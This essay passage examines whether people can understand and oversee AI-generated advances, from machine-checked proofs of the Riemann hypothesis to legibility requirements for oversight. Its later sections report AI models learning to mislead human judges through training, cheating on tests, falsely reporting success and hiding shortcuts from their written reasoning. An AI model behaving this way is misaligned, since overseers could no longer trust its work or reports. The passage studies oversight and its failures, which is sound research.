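The physicist David Deutsch thinks the analogy is mistaken. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, excerpted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he claims that people can explain anything that can be explained. If human brains lack speed or memory, he argues, people can make up for it with computers, as they once did with pencil and paper. He thinks the claim that brains lack something no such aid could supply is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

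The second half of this reply needs more argument. McGinn's hidden property of the brain is entirely natural, and a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand. Chomsky objects that the search for explanations could go on forever without covering everything, just as English has infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek. That is a fair point about infinity, but English speakers can learn Greek, so the analogy does not show that there is a limit to what people can understand.

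The first half relies on a result from the theory of computation, which suggests this argument:

1. A person with pen, paper and enough time can carry out any computation by following instructions one at a time.
2. Whatever an AI does when it understands an idea is a computation.
3. Therefore, a person could carry out every step of what the AI does.
4. Therefore, a person could understand the idea.

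The first three steps are plausible if "enough time" can mean a very long time. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) typically performs about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word.

The last step does not follow. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to write replies so good that they take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

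One reply is that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch says something similar about a person with a pencil. Even if that is right, it doesn't help an overseer, who is in the man's position. The commenter also says that in kindergarten they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic without any idea what they were for. If they had forgotten one of the rules, they could not have worked it out again.

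But Searle's example doesn't show that Chinese is beyond the man. More than a billion people understand it, and he could probably learn it too if someone showed him what the characters refer to. Following the rules is a very bad way to learn Chinese, just as working through an AI's calculations by hand would be a very bad way to learn its ideas. Neither fact is evidence that a person couldn't learn the language or the ideas from a good teacher.

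The universality argument still shows that people with a computer to do the arithmetic can find out what an AI would conclude in any case they choose, change one detail and see whether the answer changes, and carry out any mechanical check, none of which a chimpanzee can do. If people have a permanent limit, it must be in their ability to turn a process they can follow into ideas they can use.

### Memory, speed and lifespan

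Many people who doubt that any idea is completely beyond human understanding still accept that human minds are small and slow. Wolpert notes that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, and nobody can study for 300 years. Boudry and colleagues accept such limits, but distinguish what a brain can do alone from what it can do with help. Climate scientists can model the atmosphere with mathematics and computers, though none could do it in their head. The scientific community understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist does.

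They therefore expect that people who approach the limits of understanding will feel as if they are sinking into a swamp rather than hitting a wall. Each advance will take more effort than the last, but progress will never have to stop. They think anyone who claims otherwise should show that no possible combination of aids would help. This is sensible advice for scientists, who can keep trying, but it doesn't assure an overseer that understanding will arrive before a decision is due, or at all.

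How much collaboration helps depends on the structure of the material. Suppose an advance takes 200 years to learn. If it consists of ten independent subjects that take 20 years each, ten specialists could cover it. If each year's material depends on everything before it, adding people does not help, because anyone taking over from a student at year 40 would first need 40 years to catch up. Better teaching might still shorten the sequence, as it has for calculus, which students now learn in a year or two although mathematicians took generations to work it out.

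Specialists also have to put their parts together. Ten reviewers could each approve a section of a safety argument and miss a mistake in how the sections connect. To avoid this, each reviewer needs to state their conclusion in a form the rest can use, and some ideas may be harder to summarize this way than others.

People can often understand something without picturing it. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, which mathematicians can describe exactly but probably cannot visualize. Sliding a line sideways makes a square, sliding a square makes a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The number of corners doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16. The number of edges also doubles, and each corner traces out one more as it moves, so a cube's 12 edges become 24 + 8 = 32. Someone who follows this can check a claim about a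 tesseract's corners without picturing the shape.

Chomsky thinks that after Newton, scientists quietly stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. If he is right, science may have lost something important, but an overseer can still judge a theory as long as the theory itself is intelligible.

### Chess endings without a principle

Sometimes we may lack an explanation because no short one exists. An *endgame tablebase* is a database that lists whether each chess position with a given set of pieces is won, lost or drawn with perfect play, and how many moves a win takes. Programs build it by working backward from every possible checkmate.

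Perfect play can be extraordinarily long. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the longest known wins:

| Pieces on the board, including kings | Longest known win |
|---|---|
| 5 | 115 moves |
| 6 | 262 moves |
| 7 | 549 moves |
| 8, without pawns | 584 moves |

(The last figure counts moves until a capture leads to a simpler winning position, so it isn't directly comparable with the others, which count moves to checkmate.)

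In the 262-move win, a rook and a knight beat two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. Yet anyone who knows the rules can check a single entry against its neighbors. A position is a win in 262 moves if White has a move after which every reply allows a win in 261 or fewer, and no move that wins sooner. This check explains why a knight move is correct, but only in the sense that every alternative is slower or fails to win.

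Players do understand some of these endings. The chess composer Alexey Troitsky analyzed the ending of two knights against a pawn long before computers could, and tablebases later confirmed much of his work. In the 1990s, the grandmaster John Nunn used computer databases to write three books about more than 20 types of ending. Nobody knows of any principles that the longest wins follow, but such principles might exist.

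A chess tablebase contains a vast number of correct answers but no new idea about chess, so it is not a conceptual advance. People's failure to understand a 549-move win is therefore not evidence that some concept is beyond them. If an AI found a short principle behind such wins, that would be a conceptual advance, and players could test it by learning it and trying to win the ending. Grandmasters did something similar, with partial success, when they learned from AlphaZero's moves.

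### Does a short idea have to be teachable?

This contrast suggests an argument for optimism. A conceptual advance explains many facts with a few ideas, so it is much shorter than the facts it replaces, and people can learn short things.

The earlier example of *n*² + 3*n* shows how this works. A pupil could test similar formulas one by one, or she could settle infinitely many of them in a few lines by noticing that *n*² + *kn* equals *n*(*n* + *k*). If *k* is odd, either *n* or *n* + *k* must be even, so the product is always even. If *k* is even, any odd *n* gives an odd product.

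An idea must be quick to apply, as well as short, for people to use it. The rules of chess and the method of working backward from checkmate fit on a few pages, and a computer can use them to rebuild the seven-piece tablebases, which occupy over 18 terabytes. A player who memorizes those pages still can't win those endgames, because applying the method takes too much calculation for a person.

A more serious objection is that an idea may be short only for someone who already has many other concepts. Mathlib entries that build on many others, for example, are short for a reader who knows the library but too long to read for one who has to expand every term. An AI might express its advance in one sentence that uses a thousand concepts no human has.

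The theory of computation has a precise version of this problem. Let K_A(*x*) be the length of the shortest program in language A that produces some data *x*, and K_B(*x*) the same for language B. If both are general-purpose programming languages, then for every *x*,

K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*.

The constant *c* is the length of a program, written in A, that runs programs written in B. Putting that program in front of the short description in B gives a description in A. The value of *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*.

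If A represents human concepts and B an AI's, *c* is like the length of a course in the AI's concepts. People would have to take it only once, and every later idea in those concepts would then be short for them too. But *c* can be any finite size. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, will read 1.5 billion words in 50 years. Nobody could finish a longer course, and learning is much slower than reading. The theorem also concerns only the length of the instructions, which people could follow without understanding anything, as Searle's man follows his rule book.

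An optimist can reply that people don't have to learn the thousand concepts all at once. If each one explains something by itself, people can learn them in order and confirm that each is useful before going on to the next, as pupils learn arithmetic before algebra. This is a good reply when the concepts are useful separately, but a thousand easy steps may still take longer than a human lifetime.

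Some concepts may also be useless until the learner has many others, just as force is of little use without mass. An overseer might then have to study for years before they could test anything, and until then they could not tell whether the AI's idea was beyond them, badly taught or nonsense.

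## Proofs that are known to be correct but not yet understood

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this difficulty, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. A *machine-checked proof* is written in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer program verifies every step. In 2026 AI systems produced such proofs for several famous problems, and people have understood some much faster than others.

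### What people still have to read

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A human or an AI may find the proof by any method, because the *kernel*, the program inside Lean that checks proofs, checks only the finished proof. The proof can use anything in Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

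People don't have to read a proof that the kernel has checked, but someone still has to read the statement, because the kernel can't check whether it is the theorem people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard's short piece of code looks like that theorem, but its statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

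That mistake is fairly harmless, because the kernel should reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If a typo required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no exponent would qualify, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

The reader also has to check the definitions the statement uses. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

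He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against some mistakes, because if a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But a definition that let too much onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

Sometimes the code proves something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of the theorems it released in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the main result. OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, but someone who saw the paper alongside correct Lean code might easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

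People must also trust the kernel. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in it. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that a form of set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so the supervisor had an AI translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method. To be accepted, a false proof would then have to trigger similar bugs in two unrelated systems.

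*Asking the Right Question* (2026) proposes using formal proofs to oversee AI, because they reduce the human's work to "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant". This check is easy when the statement is short and uses definitions that experts have already vetted.

### When checking is easier than finding

This kind of oversight relies on the premise that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. Someone looking for the proof faces 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, while someone who already has it needs to check only 100 steps. Good mathematicians and AI systems narrow the search, but checking is still easier. De Moura reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

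Nobody knows in general how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. A standard example is *3-SAT*, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to variables so that every condition on a list holds. A typical condition is "A or B or not C". With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released an AI's refutation of it on October 26, 2026, so finding solutions is easier than many computer scientists had assumed. Whether finding solutions can be as easy as checking them is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. Overseers needn't worry about this, because they only need checking to be fast.

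Checking a proof is easy because mathematicians have agreed on what the terms mean and what counts as a valid step. Philosophers can use some of the same methods. In 2013, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used theorem provers to check a version of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. The programs confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises. The researchers later discovered that the premises in Gödel's original version contradict each other.

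This did not settle whether God exists, because the dispute is mainly about the premises, such as the claim that necessary existence is a "positive" property. Judging that claim takes much the same kind of thinking as asking whether God exists. Checking an argument can even be harder than coming up with it. Anselm wrote an earlier argument of this type in the eleventh century, and philosophers still disagree about where it goes wrong. Arguments about AI safety often involve fuzzy tasks of this kind, where no program can replace the reader's judgement.

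### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for this number is off by less than 20 billion.

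On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written by hand. Alpöge did not provide a readable account of the argument. One expert told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's blog about AI and mathematics, that his short accompanying note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

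The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. That is reassuring because Claude had helped produce both the proof and con-leche.

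News reports have given very different lengths for the proof in ordinary prose. Alpöge first put it at more than 250,000 pages, and Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, repeated that figure on December 4, after Alpöge had withdrawn it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge called the figure a "joke" and had deliberately made the text as long as he could. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Even that is a poor guide to how much there is to understand, since Alpöge also bet that "most is unnecessary in the end".

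He was soon proved right about the code. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. A full-time reader spending ten seconds on each line would need almost 24 years for the original and about five months for the readable version. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact version passed every check the next day.

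Understanding has come more slowly. In late November, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports. Several people have been trying to change this:

- Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that bound to thirteen further claims. The guide doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright.
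- Jimmie Adriazola, also using AI, produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust.
- Bartosz Naskręcki made an interactive map that links the parts of the argument to the Lean code.
- On December 2, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation, which still lacks a proof of one arithmetic bound.

A mathematician can therefore follow much of the outline while relying on Lean for the missing parts. Hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years (Torres, 2026, *No. 035*).

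Axiom has already extended the method to related hypotheses, though its results depend on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized as part of the proof. Applying an idea to new cases is normally good evidence of understanding it, but if an AI did much of the work, it is weaker evidence that people understand the idea.

Alpöge's proof was correct, though people could not read it. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released a rival proof that people could read but that was wrong. He had written it without AI, in 940 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems within hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo had released an unfinished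 draft in a hurry, so this was hardly a fair comparison of humans and AI.

### Proofs that people understood sooner

The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It allows zeros off Riemann's line, but not arbitrarily close to the edges of the strip that could contain them. OpenAI released an AI's proof on October 6, 2026, and experts had worked through it by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this proof revealed hidden connections between existing concepts. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

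A new connection between familiar ideas can be a conceptual advance, and the specialists needed less than two weeks to make sense of this one. But the proof relied partly on techniques that two of them, Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, had pioneered, so they had far less to learn than most other mathematicians would have.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People who can simplify a proof have usually understood it, but simplification is a less reliable sign of understanding now that AI can help with it.

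Since 1947, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the six-dimensional sphere has a *complex structure*, a consistent way of labeling its points with triples of complex numbers. On August 23, 2026, Alpöge announced that it does, with a paper of nearly 100 pages that he had written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed.

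Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, wrote a clearer version and did enough of the calculations to convince himself. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI formally proved a version of the result. But Abouzaid told the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, in *Transformation*, that the effort to understand Alpöge's proof and connect it to the formal one had "just begun".

| Result | Release in 2026 | Check | Human understanding |
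|---|---|---|---|
| Six-dimensional sphere | August 23 | Formal proof of one version by early September | Just beginning in early September |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | October 6 | Experts had worked through it by October 19 | Experts had unpacked it by October 19 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (refuted) | October 26 | Machine-checked proof on release | Simpler proofs within days |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | November 21 | Partial in early December |

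The Riemann proof was harder to understand partly because of its form. Torres reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, places it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Kakaes that the proof also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which few people know in full.

There is less evidence that the proof uses concepts too strange for people to learn. Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics "as far as mathematicians can yet tell". Zador is not a mathematician, and it is too early to be sure, but the proof looks like an example of the mildest kind of illegibility, in which the first explanation fails and a better one might succeed.

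Poor organization may also be to blame, as it was for some of the length of the OpenAI proofs that Aryal studied. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that AI systems may fail to introduce definitions for recurring patterns. The Riemann proof was shortened enormously, which fits this suggestion. But a shorter proof isn't always clearer, since Sernau's readable version is four times as long as the compact one.

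Alpöge thinks the real lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If so, people might need new concepts to understand the proof even though Claude did not need them to find it. Someone would still have to discover those concepts, which would be a further advance.

### Is an unread proof enough?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that people have to be able to grasp a proof and explain it to each other. Otherwise, they think, working through it can't give someone a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone else's word, as an ordinary proof does. They want to define a proof as something that also gives people insight, which 17 million lines of unread code do not.

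Running the checkers oneself, rather than taking Alpöge's word, is open to anyone but difficult in practice. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof, but his computer ran out of memory trying to compile the 13 million lines of code, and he succeeded only when Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. Most mathematicians will believe such results because somebody else ran the code. De Toffoli and Duede recognize that mathematicians already trust each other for work outside their expertise, so the difference is one of degree.

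De Toffoli and Duede's argument explains well what the Riemann proof lacks, but it gives little reason to doubt the theorem. Under their definition, mathematicians would now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having a proof of it. People could adopt this definition, but it wouldn't change how confident they should be in the theorem. Intelligible arguments can also mislead people for decades. Kakaes reports that an influential 1996 paper asserted that the six-dimensional sphere could not have a complex structure, which may have discouraged people from looking for one.

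Understanding can also come before formal verification, as it did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts had understood the proof for about three decades before Claude formalized it, so the formal version added certainty but not insight. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao asks mathematicians to put less weight on producing proofs and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing them. It also includes *canonicalization*, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this the most valuable part of the process.

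On this view, accepting Alpöge's proof was reasonable, but much of the valuable work remains. AI could do some of it, as the recent guides and rewrites suggest. But Tao calls AI's record on explanation "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the interesting parts. An overseer needs the opposite, since the interesting parts are often where an argument could go wrong.

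### Fields without a proof checker

Without Lean, a panel of number theorists judging Alpöge's four-page note and Masullo's 940-page manuscript would probably have found the mistakes in the manuscript eventually. They would also have dismissed the note as nonsense, which would have been sensible with no other evidence. People who review conceptual arguments about AI safety work without Lean, so they can't easily separate a correct argument they don't understand from a bad one.

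A proof checker also helps people trying to explain a proof. Sernau's team removed more than 99% of the original code, and a day later other people could confirm that the compact version still proved the same theorems. Someone simplifying a safety argument may drop a qualification that the conclusion depends on. The simpler version would be easier to read and might be more convincing, but no program could check whether it still supported the conclusion.

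Formal proof can help with some safety questions, such as whether a piece of software meets a precise specification. It helps much less with a claim such as "this AI will not deceive its operators". Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but there is no equally precise, agreed definition of deception. If an AI proved that a system never meets some formal definition of deception, overseers would still have to check that the definition covers everything that worried them.

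Success in mathematics is also weak evidence that AI will be equally good at conceptual work elsewhere. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". A developer can train an AI on whether the kernel accepts its proofs. But if the only test is whether people find an argument convincing, training on it may teach the AI to be convincing whether or not it is right.

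## Whether demanding an explanation keeps out deception

Overseers who have no proof checker could adopt a simple rule instead: accept nothing from an AI until they understand why it is right. The AI researcher Sam Bowman describes a hope of this kind in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Every answer that people rely on would ultimately rest on something for which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The argument that such a legibility requirement keeps out false and deceptive claims goes roughly like this:

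1. If a claim is false, any argument for it contains a mistake, either a false premise or a step that doesn't follow.
2. A full explanation sets out the whole argument.
3. An overseer who goes through the whole argument will notice the mistake.
4. Therefore, an overseer who accepts only fully explained claims will not accept false ones.

The argument needs testing because overseers only know whether an explanation seems good to them, and explanations of false claims can seem good too.

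### Mistakes outside the explanation

The first premise is true of deductive arguments such as mathematical proofs, because valid steps from true premises never lead to a false conclusion. It is less clear whether it is true of arguments from evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that has written ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, which is about fifty times higher.

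Each paper could report its own experiment and its uncertainty accurately. The mistake is combining their results as if they were independent, and an explanation that goes through the papers one by one might never state that assumption.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. If a report describes nine tests that a model passed and omits a tenth that it failed, every sentence in it may be true. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions and one side had to defend a wrong answer. The dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading when taken together.

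A full explanation therefore has to include the assumptions that connect the evidence and anything important that counts against the claim. An overseer can't tell from the explanation alone whether something is missing. Questions help with some kinds of evasion, such as ambiguous statements. Barnes and Christiano proposed questioning a saved copy of an AI debater that doesn't know which part of its argument the debate later focused on. A dishonest AI would have to commit to one meaning early or risk contradicting its copy.

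### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Overseers can also read a mistake and fail to notice it. An AI might hide one deliberately, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could mislead their reviewers without any scheming. They consider agents that do safety research on the next generation of AI, and give three main reasons why reviewers may find these agents' mistakes harder to spot than those of human researchers:

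- *Pressure to look right.* Developers train AI agents on human approval. Where human judgement is systematically flawed, approval is a poor guide to correctness, and the mistakes that survive training will be the ones people don't notice.
- *Unfamiliar mistakes.* An agent might test whether a model is scheming and give the file a name that reveals the purpose of the test to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
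- *Arguments people cannot follow.* A method for making a very advanced AI safe may depend on alien concepts, or on rules of thumb that an AI learned from patterns in vast amounts of data.

They add that agents can produce research faster than people can carefully review it, and that agents with the same training are likely to share mistakes. Human scientists make lasting mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. That delay did little harm, but people who release a dangerous AI may not have that long to discover their mistake.

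A legibility requirement works best against arguments that people cannot follow. Bowkis and colleagues worry that mistakes in such arguments would be impossible to identify, but overseers who enforced the requirement would reject all of these arguments, including some correct ones. The requirement is less useful against unfamiliar mistakes. An agent could clearly explain the purpose, method and results of its experiment but leave out the name of a file, which no reviewer would think to ask for.

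The harm done by pressure to look right depends on how training changes the model's mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and reviewers would catch 90 of them. If training removes 80 of those 90 and leaves the ten that reviewers would miss, 20 mistakes remain. Reviewers still miss ten, which is now half of the total, but this is only dangerous if they find few mistakes and conclude that few exist. Training is much more harmful if it also turns mistakes that reviewers would have caught into ones they miss.

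### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training can teach language models to mislead people. *RLHF*, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually works by training one program to predict which answers people will approve, then training a language model to produce answers that this program scores highly. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They rewarded the second model when its programs passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

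They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told the judges whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | Judgements that were wrong overall, before and after |
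|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings by careful evaluators | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were hardly more likely to be correct. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the mistakes themselves had become more convincing. In the first experiment, people choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

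Suppose half of the claims an overseer sees are false, and the overseer accepts 90% of the true ones. If the overseer also accepts 41% of the false claims, 31% of the accepted claims will be false. Accepting 65% of the false claims would raise that share to 42%.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

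The study is better evidence against hurried review than against a strict legibility requirement. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Most people would need roughly 15 minutes to read one, but the judges had three minutes. An overseer with enough time to read the whole passage would have caught many more of the mistakes.

Demanding an explanation would probably have helped with the programs, even under time pressure. After training, the wrong programs were more tangled, so the judges stopped trying to follow the logic and ran their own tests instead, which the programs often passed. An overseer who refused any program they couldn't follow would have rejected many of these. The arguments about passages, however, became more consistent and their fallacies subtler, so people who demanded a clear explanation would have received a clear but fallacious one.

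These models were very small by current standards, but similar problems have appeared in much larger ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and exaggerated reports of unfinished work. They also cite developers' own evaluations on impossible programming tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They think many such mistakes are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as people give AI agents work that is harder to verify.

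### Deception with and without intent

A deceptive AI believes a claim is false and wants people to accept it. A sincerely mistaken AI may produce an equally convincing argument. Wen and colleagues studied a third possibility, in which training rewards whatever convinces people and the model becomes misleading without any developer intending it.

Methods that detect deliberate deception may not detect other kinds. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether its output is flawed. A similar probe had been tested on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound program, it picked out the flawed one 99.3% of the time. On the model that had become misleading through ordinary training, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing.

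A legibility requirement lets overseers look for false premises in an AI's argument without needing to know whether the AI included them on purpose. But motives still matter, because a deceptive AI will try to lead overseers away from a flaw, whereas a sincerely mistaken one may help them look for it. A deceptive AI could also satisfy the requirement without saying anything false, by explaining only the true claims that favor the decision it wants people to make.

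Demanding explanations can make an AI's account of its own work less honest if developers punish it for what it admits. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by what it admitted would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

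A legibility requirement doesn't have to create this pressure, because overseers can reject a bad argument without anyone training the AI on their decision. But a developer who wants an AI's work to pass review has an obvious reason to train it on past reviews, and the AI may then learn to leave out whatever led reviewers to reject its work.

### More explanation, more persuasion

An overseer who asks for an explanation also gives the AI an opportunity to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations, that measured how persuasive AI is. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

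The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies they thought they could argue for best, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

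The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words on average, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. By then, the debaters had also had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

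These experiments measured how far opinions moved but didn't check whether they moved towards the truth, so people who changed their minds may have learned something useful. The topics were also public policy questions, and the participants had no duty to find flaws in what they heard. Still, a rapid supply of relevant facts looks much like a good explanation, so overseers can't assume they would recognize persuasion by its style. Slowing the AI down would reduce its influence, but even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

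### Arguments too large to search

Overseers can rely on AIs to find some of each other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. For example, one AI might write a large change to a computer program, and the other might object that a certain function gives the wrong result. They narrow the argument to one step in that function, and then to which version of a piece of software the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

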